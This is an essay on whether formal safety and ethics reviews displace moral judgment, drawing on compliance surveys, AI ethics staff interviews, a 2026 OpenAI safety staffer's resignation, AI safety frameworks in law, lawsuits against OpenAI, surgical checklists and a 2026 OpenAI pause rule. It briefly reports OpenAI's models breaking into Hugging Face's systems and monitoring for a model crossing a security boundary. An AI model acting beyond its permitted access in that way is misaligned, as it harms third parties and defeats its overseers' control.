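These surveys don't support dropping rules. Employees who saw a strong compliance orientation also did better on several outcomes, and Killingsworth, a critic of rule-based programs, calls their codes and training "absolutely necessary". A values-oriented program without rules would also leave a junior tester with little protection against a senior manager who claimed to share the company's values and wanted to launch quickly.

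### Cause and effect in the surveys

The surveys asked the same people about the program and its results at the same time, so a third factor could explain the link. Suppose half of a company's employees like working there, and in that half, 80 percent describe the ethics program as values-oriented and 80 percent would report misconduct. In the other half, both figures are 30 percent. Even if employees' opinions of the program have no connection with their willingness to report within either half, the two will be linked across the whole company, because employees who like working there are more likely to give both answers.

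A survey of the whole company would still find a large difference:

| | Number of employees | Would report misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| See the program as values-oriented | 550 | 66% |
| Do not | 450 | 41% |

A consultant might tell this company that a values campaign would raise reporting by 25 percentage points, when it would have no effect. The causation could also be reversed, if people who behave well assume that their employer does too.

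Danielle Warren, Joseph Gaspar and William Laufer (2014) got closer to a causal answer by surveying employees of an American bank before and after it introduced formal ethics training. Two years after a single session, employees still reported seeing less unethical behaviour, had stronger intentions to behave ethically, and thought more highly of how the bank managed ethics. The bank's stated values became more important to them at first, but that gain had faded by the end of the second year.

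This partly contradicts the theory behind values-oriented programs. If employees behaved better because they had absorbed the company's values, the improvement should have faded as those values did. They may instead have learned what counted as a violation and what their colleagues expected, which is closer to what a compliance program teaches. But the study had no comparison bank, so something else that changed over those years might explain the improvement, and people can report seeing less misconduct even when the amount hasn't fallen.

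*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined decades of research on unethical choices at work. Once other influences were accounted for, merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference, but enforcing one was associated with fewer unethical choices. In a 2015 survey of about 5,000 American workers, Muel Kaptein found that people saw less unethical behaviour in organisations whose ethics programs had more parts, such as a code, training and a reporting line. This survey has the same weakness as the earlier ones, because well-run companies may have fuller programs and also behave better.

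It is harder to know whether appeals to values work by themselves. Killingsworth's essay relies partly on an experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, in which students reported their own test scores and could cheat without being caught. Students who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not seem to cheat at all, while students who recalled books from high school did. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication with 4,674 participants at 19 laboratories. Recalling the Ten Commandments had no detectable effect, and the tiny difference between the groups was toward more cheating.

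Killingsworth also cites an experiment in which business students played managers and read a memo from the chief executive. One version praised a culture of doing "what it takes to be competitive", and the other a culture of doing what is right. Among students who read the competitive memo, those who strongly believed that business is inherently moral were 33 times more likely than the average participant to inflate an insurance claim. That can be literally true only if at most about 3 percent of all participants inflated a claim, since no group's rate can exceed 100 percent. The figure is more likely an odds ratio, which can make a difference in behaviour sound much larger than it is. People plausibly do what they think the boss wants, but this number is poor evidence of how strong that tendency is.

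The research gives moderate support to combining enforced rules with values that managers act on, and little support to relying on either alone. None of these studies measured whether employees approved a harmful product because it had passed a review. They studied misconduct such as lying and stealing, but a formal review can displace employees' moral judgment without any such misconduct.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

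*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, deals more directly with product decisions. It draws on interviews with 25 people who work on ethics at technology companies, and describes three main obstacles to getting ethics into product development. The companies organised work around launches, so a concern that might delay one was unwelcome. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical problems were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to hear about products and influence them.

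As a result, raising an ethical issue was often a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. An ethics worker who objected to a product could seem to be making trouble for colleagues, whereas reporting a security flaw was a recognised part of an engineer's job.

Ali and colleagues call the company's policies "decoupled" from what its teams did, since its published principles had little effect on daily work. This is closer to skipping a review than to displacement, because teams can hardly rely too much on a procedure they mostly ignore. It also suggests that more formal procedure could help. Ethics staff who have to persuade each team through personal contacts would have more influence with a required meeting before every launch and the authority to delay the launch.

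*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, gives more reason to worry about procedure. It draws on interviews with "ethics owners", people whose job was to make ethics part of how a technology company works. Their work had to fit three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can work out ethical problems for themselves, that technical tools can solve them, and that ethics must not hurt the business. The ideas that did best were training courses, checklists and other things a product team could complete. It was much harder to get companies to consider the view that a profitable product should not exist.

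Together, the two studies suggest a dilemma for ethics staff. They depend on goodwill and can easily lose influence if there is no formal process. A formal process gives them more influence, but mainly over questions that fit it. For example, a worker who gets a fairness test added to every launch has made real progress, but may find a year later that colleagues regard fairness as whatever the test measures.

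Interviews like these show how a problem can arise but not how common it is. People who take ethics jobs are probably more likely than most to notice ethical failures, and they may blame the company for arguments they deserved to lose. A product manager at the same meeting might say the objection was vague, came too late and offered no alternative. Both studies predate the large safety teams and published frameworks that AI companies now have, and covered technology companies generally.

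### David Robinson's resignation

A more recent account comes from David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

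Robinson explained the decision in an essay for The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's account, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

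*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wrote that his colleagues "try to make good choices," but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He also considered whether he should have stayed to push for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues "seldom had the chance to consider big changes, much less to actually make them."

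This resembles what Ali and colleagues heard about companies that organise everything around launches. It also shows that a company can publish a detailed safety report with every major release while the person in charge of the reports thinks its whole approach is unsafe. Readers of the 12 reports could not have learned of this view from the test results.

However, Robinson's account is only weak evidence that formal review displaces moral judgment. He complains mainly about speed and inexperience. While at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. His recommendations are also in some ways more formal than what OpenAI does now. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

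Robinson also thinks the discussion has to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the culture inside the companies. That fits the research on ethics programs fairly well, because nuclear plants and airports have both strict rules and staff who are supposed to take them seriously. But he doubts that companies will change enough by themselves, and wants stronger outside incentives for safety.

OpenAI disagreed. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said the company makes sure its models do not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to the statement, OpenAI is also strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, expanding its work with outside evaluators, and improving monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier.

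The part about holding models back is true, since OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But most of the reply lists technical and organisational measures, and Robinson had complained that people had too little time to think. A company can add monitoring and outside evaluators without giving its staff more time, and the extra work might leave them with less.

Robinson is one person, writing after a serious incident, and acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. Some readers quoted by 爱范儿 suggested that people who resign from AI companies over conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable, but disclosure wouldn't show whether Robinson's description of OpenAI is accurate. Other employees could say whether it is, if they felt free to talk. That may be harder now. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers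 whom OpenAI dismissed at about the same time, wrote in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

An anonymous survey run by an outside organisation would be a better source than a resignation essay or a spokesperson. The organisation could ask employees whether they had time to raise doubts before the last launch, whether they kept any to themselves, and whom they think the safety report is meant to protect. Repeating the survey after each major change to the review process would show whether their answers changed, which the surveys of 1999 could not.

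## How formal approval persuades courts and the public

Outsiders know much less than employees about how seriously a company takes its own reviews. Judges, customers and journalists can usually see that a safety committee exists, but not what its members say to each other. They have to judge the company partly by its visible procedures, which is why those procedures can make it seem legitimate.

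The sociologist Lauren Edelman worked out how this happens by studying employers' responses to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, although no statute explicitly required them. Lawyers told employers that these structures would protect them in court, then cited the structures when defending them. Judges began to treat the structures as a sign that an employer was fair, and eventually as part of what obeying the law meant. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates help define what counts as obeying it.

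### Judges and employers' policies

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It defined "deference" as a judge taking a structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the structure worked. Judges deferred more often over time. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout, and when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

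Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) report in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that, in the same sample, trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Appeal judges deferred in no opinions before 1980, but in almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

In one 1984 case, a man said a hospital had fired him because of his race. An appeals court counted his failure to use the hospital's grievance procedure against him, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In 2000, a New York court observed that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for an employer whose harassment policy told a woman to report the problem to her immediate supervisor, the person she was accusing.

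Other judges examined employers' rules more closely. In a 1986 case, an electricity company defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled in her favor, finding that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway.

Estimates by Krieger and her co-authors imply that an employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to. For an employee with a 43 percent chance, the sample average, deference to one structure would lower that chance to about 20 percent. If the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would have been about 19 percent, so employers gained nearly as much when judges deferred without examining the structure.

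Judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out from written opinions, but they doubt that it fully explains the link between mentioning a policy and ruling for the employer. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked to end a case without a trial, although judges deciding such requests are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee.

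A more serious limitation is that the researchers had no independent measure of whether each employer had discriminated, and a judge who reasons badly can still reach the right result. Judges are also legally correct to give procedures some attention in certain harassment cases, because two Supreme Court decisions in 1998 made a complaints procedure part of an employer's defence. But judges deferred even more often in cases about an employer's motive, which those decisions did not cover.

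Judges came to rely more on these structures just as they were becoming standard. This is odd in one respect, because a structure becomes weaker evidence of fairness as more employers adopt it. Suppose that 30 percent of fair employers have a grievance procedure and only 10 percent of unfair ones do. Having the procedure then triples the odds that an employer is fair. If the figures later rise to 95 and 90 percent, having it raises those odds by only about 6 percent.

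### The *Presumed Fair* experiments

Psychologists have found a similar effect in people who are not judges. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reported six experiments in which White people or White men learned about a possible case of discrimination. Some also learned that the company had a diversity policy, training program or award, while others read similar material that did not mention diversity. In the last experiment, managers instead listed what their own employer did about either diversity or the environment.

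| Participants | What they considered | What they rated | With diversity measure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 White men | A shortlist of seven men and three women, from equally qualified applicants | Support for a lawsuit by the women (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 White male students | Women paid 81 percent of what equally qualified men earned | Whether there was sex discrimination (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
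| 61 White men | A news report on a real lawsuit against the drug company Novartis | Validity of the women's claim (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 White adults | A Black broker's lawsuit | Validity of the claim (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 White people with management experience | A Black employee's complaint | Validity of the claim (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

In the Novartis experiment, the two versions differed by a single sentence, which mentioned that *Working Mother* magazine had listed the company among the 100 best for ten years running.

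The remaining experiment, with 245 White adults, is weaker evidence than it first seems. Participants who read a diversity statement rated the company slightly fairer to minorities than other participants did (4.63 out of 7 compared with 4.33). But among participants who saw that the company promoted 28 percent of its White staff and only 10 percent of its minority staff, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The promotion figures affected ratings much more than the statement did.

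Most of the samples were small, and several results only just reached statistical significance. The effect was also limited, since the students who read about unequal pay still mostly suspected discrimination, even when the company had diversity training. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, in *It's fair for us*, later found a similar effect among women, but some of the same researchers ran both sets of experiments. The real jury in the Novartis case, which heard weeks of evidence instead of reading one article, found against the company in 2010.

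### Programs that changed something

Trusting a company because of its procedures is reasonable if the procedures work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, checked this for diversity programs. They combined federal data on the staff of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted which program. They then estimated how each program changed the share of managers from three groups:

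| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +14% | +30% | +10% |
| Staff responsible for diversity | +9% | +14% | +14% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −6% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | No clear change | No clear change | −8% |

These changes are relative to a low starting point. The 30 percent rise for Black women, for example, was from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers.

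Programs worked best when they made a specific person or group responsible for results. Training also worked better for White women in workplaces that did this. Outside pressure helped too, since discrimination lawsuits were followed by gains for all three groups.

Employers chose their own programs, so the ones that set up committees may already have been keener to change. The study compared each workplace with its own past and ran several further checks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also measured who became a manager, not how fairly anyone was treated. Still, judges would have had some evidence for treating a working diversity committee as a mildly good sign, and almost none for being impressed by a training course. The equivalent for an AI company is to ask whether its safety committee has a budget, a named person in charge and results to report.

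### The panel that let the Tuskegee study continue

In 1932, the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and kept withholding effective treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1966 and again in 1968. In February 1969, the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked a panel of doctors to decide whether the study should continue. None of them was Black. One, Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the men, but the others favoured continuing. Officials could now tell Buxtun that experts had considered his objection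 and rejected it. The study lasted three more years, until Buxtun went to the press and Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported it. In 1973, a federal advisory panel concluded that the study had been "ethically unjustified" from the start.

The 1969 panel considered whether to treat the men, so this is partly a case of bad judgment. But its members handled the question largely as a medical one, weighing the risks of giving penicillin to older men against the value of the data, and nobody at the meeting spoke for the men. Their approval satisfied the agency but was useless as a public defence, and it made the government look worse once newspaper readers learned what the doctors had approved.

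### The interrogation memos

An approval can protect the people who act on it more reliably when it comes from a government's own lawyers. On 1 August 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which later supported the boat strikes, issued two opinions on interrogation, both signed by Jay Bybee. The first, written mainly by John Yoo, advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of something like organ failure or death. The second approved ten techniques, including waterboarding, for the CIA to use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

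The second opinion relied on what the CIA had told the lawyers, including an assurance that repetition of the techniques would "not be substantial". The CIA's inspector general later found that interrogators had poured water on Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month, so the lawyers' approval of one practice had become cover for a considerably worse one.

The department withdrew the first opinion in 2004, after it leaked. The next year, Congress gave American officials a defence if they had not known an interrogation practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice was to be an important factor in judging this. In 2006, Congress extended the defence back to September 2001. In 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the legal advice. Prosecutors investigated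 interrogators who might have gone beyond that advice, but closed the last cases in 2012 without charging anyone.

There are good reasons not to punish officials who rely on legal advice. An interrogator can't be expected to out-argue the Justice Department, and officials who could go to prison for trusting its opinions might refuse dangerous but legal work. But these reasons don't make what an official did right.

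The protection also makes favourable opinions more valuable, which puts more pressure on the lawyers who write them. One remedy is to hold the lawyers responsible instead. The department's ethics office found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but in 2010 a senior official, David Margolis, overruled it and concluded that they had only shown poor judgment. Nobody disciplined the lawyers, and the interrogators could still defend themselves by citing the lawyers' advice.

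### Safety frameworks become law

AI companies' procedures have become a legal standard within about three years. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers followed with their own frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for something similar, and signing is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

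This is close to the last step in Edelman's account, except that judges gradually came to rely on employers' structures, often without noticing, whereas legislators adopted the idea of a safety framework openly and could have demanded more. Because legislators now require every large developer to have a framework, having one is almost no evidence of good conduct.

OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework as an account of how it meets these rules, and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In December 2025, Anthropic had likewise published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Both compliance documents sort models' capabilities into tiers and cover cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control over a model.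 OpenAI's also covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU code.

Legal pressure can therefore widen the list of harms a company examines, since OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion from its own framework. The law has less effect on how strictly a company treats those harms.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from a compliance framework lets a company promise more in the policy than it would dare to in a document that a prosecutor might enforce. But the public may confuse the two. OpenAI says its compliance framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", so complying fully with such a document would show only that a company had met the legal minimum.

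California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a framework, makes misleading statements about it or breaks it. The law lists topics the framework must cover but lets the developer set the thresholds and decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one company promises to stop training at a low level of risk and stops slightly late, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures" and does so. The attorney general could penalise the first but not the second, even if the second company's model was far more dangerous.

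Developers therefore have a reason to word their commitments loosely enough that they are hard to break. Under its compliance framework, OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice and applies "appropriate" safety margins. Other commitments are firmer. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, although it decides what level is acceptable. It will also reassess the framework at least once a year and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

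Its legal department decides which updates the framework needs and oversees them. That makes sense for a document about legal duties, and safety staff can also propose changes. But a lawyer in that position will naturally ask what the regulator requires, which may be less than the people at risk would want.

The EU's AI Office has more power to judge the content. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, though the office's power to fine frontier developers was due to begin only in August 2026. The office may not have enough experts to overrule these developers on technical questions. Neither the EU nor California seems to have announced a penalty against a frontier developer under these rules so far, so nobody knows how closely either will check the claims in developers' paperwork.

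Customers may be easier to persuade than regulators. The technology analyst Dion Hinchcliffe told CIO Dive that large businesses already favour AI suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing, red-teaming and safeguards before release. This preference rewards careful companies if buyers can tell good testing from bad, but otherwise it rewards the companies with the most convincing documents.

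### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State prosecutors have started using OpenAI's safety claims against it. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accused the company of deceiving consumers. In a section on the marketing of ChatGPT as trustworthy and safe, it quoted OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents. A press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), also alleged that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation, and OpenAI said it was cooperating.

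Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The states still have to prove these allegations.

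In claims like these, an advertised safety process becomes a promise, and a gap between the promise and the product is evidence of deception. This gives companies a reason to be honest about their testing. It could also lead them to say less about it, since a company that never claimed to test for delusions can't have lied about doing so. Florida partly avoids this problem by also alleging in its complaint that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, so that the court would consider the harm itself.

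OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuit by pointing to its safeguards. In a press statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and added that no system can be perfect. The statement doesn't show what OpenAI will argue in court. It also gave no evidence that the safeguards work, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media had said a week earlier that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

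That version came out in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern earlier events. If so, the new protections are relevant to whether a court needs to order changes now, but they can't show that OpenAI took enough care before then.

A private lawsuit gives a better idea of how OpenAI defends itself in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company that August. In its reply, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer responded that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. A court that considered only the terms of use would be doing what the judges Edelman studied did. To go further, it would have to ask whether OpenAI expected teenagers to obey those terms and what else the chatbot told Adam.

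Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands would restrict work on self-improving models unless developers can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Judges would then have to assess something like a safety case for a frontier model, which even specialists may not know how to do.

Courts are better equipped to assess a phrase like "industry-leading". In 1932, an American appeals court considered the case of two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have warned the crews in time, but few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owners were still liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution and courts must decide for themselves what reasonable care requires. By that standard, OpenAI could have better protections than every rival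 and still not have taken reasonable care.

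## When formal review improves moral judgment

Thoughtful people who know all the facts still disagree about whether it is right to release an AI model, and the best argument for formal procedure starts from that disagreement. Judge Learned Hand could decide what reasonable care required because the law gives judges that job, but nobody has comparable authority over whether a release is right.

### Fair process where people disagree

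The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this argument for health insurers, which have to refuse some treatments because money is limited. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they point out that careful people disagree about how to ration care. Some would give priority to the sickest patients even when the same money would do more good for others. People also disagree about when small benefits to many outweigh a large benefit to a few. Insurers can't wait for philosophers to settle these questions, so Daniels and Sabin propose a standard they call accountability for reasonableness, which has four conditions:

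1. The insurer publishes its decisions and its reasons.
2. Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. Patients can appeal, and the insurer revises its decisions in the light of new evidence and arguments.
4. Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

A patient who loses may still think the decision is wrong, but knows the reasons for it and has somewhere to challenge them. Published decisions also build up like case law, so an insurer that pays for one patient's treatment has to explain why it refuses a similar patient.

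By this standard, OpenAI does fairly well on publishing test results but badly on appeals. A parent who thinks the company accepted too much risk to teenagers can complain or sue, but has no formal way to make the Safety Advisory Group review the decision again.

A committee in Seattle shows what can go wrong when people make moral judgments without such constraints. In the early 1960s, the city's kidney centre had far too few dialysis machines for the patients who would die without them. After doctors had ruled out medically unsuitable patients, seven anonymous citizens, among them a minister, a banker and a housewife, chose who would get treatment, with no fixed criteria. In 1962, Shana Alexander reported in Life magazine that they considered patients' income, marital status, education and church work. Two critics, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, later remarked that a nonconformist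 like Henry David Thoreau would have had little chance of being chosen.

The committee members asked the kind of substantive question that critics of formal review want people to ask, but they tended to favour people who lived as they did. A lottery would have involved much less moral judgment and treated poor or unconventional patients better. Formal procedure can therefore protect people with little power from the prejudices of decision-makers.

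But officials can follow a careful procedure and still approve a grave wrong. In 1924, Virginia passed a law that let state institutions sterilise people they considered "feeble-minded". The law required written notice, a hearing and a guardian for the patient, and it allowed appeals to the courts. Officials chose a young woman named Carrie Buck for a test case. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "every step in this case was taken in scrupulous compliance with the statute". Virginia went on to sterilise roughly 8,000 people.

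Defenders of procedure can reply that Buck never got a fair hearing. The historian Paul Lombardo found that Buck's lawyer had served on the institution's board, worked closely with the other side and called no witnesses. An honest lawyer might have saved Buck by showing that the diagnosis was false. But a patient who did have an intellectual disability would still have lost under the same law, and sterilising that patient would have been just as wrong.

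Daniels and Sabin have a better answer, because their second condition would probably rule out the law's reasons. Fair-minded people could hardly accept that some citizens should not have children because the state thinks too little of them. But whoever applies that condition has to decide which reasons fair-minded people would accept, and that is itself a moral judgment. A fair process needs people to make that judgment well, so the process can't replace moral judgment.

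### Surgical checklists

The same written procedure can help people think or just give them a form to fill in. Researchers have studied this most closely with the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three short pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the second pause, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise any concerns about the operation.

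Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had begun requiring hospitals to report publicly whether they used a checklist (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

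| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 20 percent in the odds of death to a rise of 3 percent. The checklist may have helped a little in Ontario, but any benefit was much smaller than the near-halving of deaths at the eight hospitals.

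One explanation is that many staff in Ontario weren't really using the checklist. Hospitals reported near-universal use, but the patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study that ticking the boxes is easy, while changing how a surgical team works takes training and time. In 2012, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 children's operations at a hospital outside Ontario whose records showed perfect compliance with the pause before the first cut. On average, staff carried out four of the pause's 13 checks, and never completed all 13.

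The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were watching. The fall in deaths was clearest at the poorer hospitals, which had more room to improve than Ontario's, where the death rate was already low.

Later studies suggest both explanations are partly right. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. In South Carolina, deaths fell at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary program to put the checklist into practice but not at the state's other hospitals, though the hospitals that volunteered may already have been better managed. The checklist seems to help where staff use it properly, but requiring it doesn't ensure that they will.

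This is encouraging for formal review in general but offers little evidence about moral judgment. Everyone in an operating theatre wants the patient to survive, and somebody has already decided to operate. But an AI company's staff may disagree about whether a product should exist.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried making people answer more open-ended questions through its Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who designed and ran the review, describe its first year in *ESR*. University ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in research, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A study that uses only existing data may never come before such a board, even if the result could help a dictator track dissidents.

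Researchers who wanted money from one of Stanford's large AI funding programs had to complete the new review first:

1. They wrote a statement, typically about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also had to give principles for reducing those risks and show how their design followed them.
2. The funding program judged the proposals on their merits and passed on the ones it wanted to support.
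3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They wrote comments and privately scored their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals, then either recommended funding or asked the researchers to respond.
5. The exchange continued until the panel was satisfied or, as a last resort, recommended against funding. The program made the final decision.

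The second half of the statement was a correction. In early versions, researchers had named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from ten of the 35 seeking small ones. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced their project's design.

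The effect looked more modest in interviews, where four of 16 researchers could name something specific they had changed. One team had planned to study well-being in buildings and was considering making privacy its main research question instead. Another researcher described spending two hours with colleagues thinking up bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want the panel to catch them missing an obvious one. A checklist of known risks would have been less likely to prompt that discussion.

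The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. That alone doesn't show the review was weak, since the panel secured changes to some of them and the program had already removed weaker applications. But some approvals look generous. One team wanted to detect stress in people at work, and the panel asked how the team's design would protect employees from oppressive employers. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They promised to emphasize privacy in their papers, and the panel accepted this.

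The evidence for the review has other weaknesses. Bernstein and colleagues didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few people had applied partly because of the review, so respondents may have been unusually interested in ethics. Nobody tested whether two panels would give the same proposal similar advice. The panel also had no members from the communities the research might affect.

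The form had a more basic limit. Researchers had to say on it what might go wrong and how they would reduce the risk, which assumes that the project will go ahead. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives". At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects. Another researcher found the last round of questions "a little bit like busy work", because the answers wouldn't change the research.

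Still, the review gave academics who usually had no say over AI research a chance to question it before anyone spent the money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to the allocation of staff positions. For an AI developer, attaching it to the allocation of computing time might work even better.

### The power to stop

The Stanford panel had influence because researchers couldn't get their funding without it. A reviewer at an AI company would need the power to stop training, testing or release to have the same influence. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that they could stop valuable work.

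OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had also stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume, and gave priority to moving safety research into the new, more secure systems. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitored work would need about 20 percent more computing.

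OpenAI also announced that if monitoring suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the process halts immediately at that point, but under OpenAI's wording, people still have to stop it.

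Under this rule, work stops when there is doubt, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove the danger. Toyota's factories have long had a similar rule. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they haven't dealt with the fault before the car reaches the end of that section. Because workers pull the cord routinely, doing so doesn't take unusual courage.

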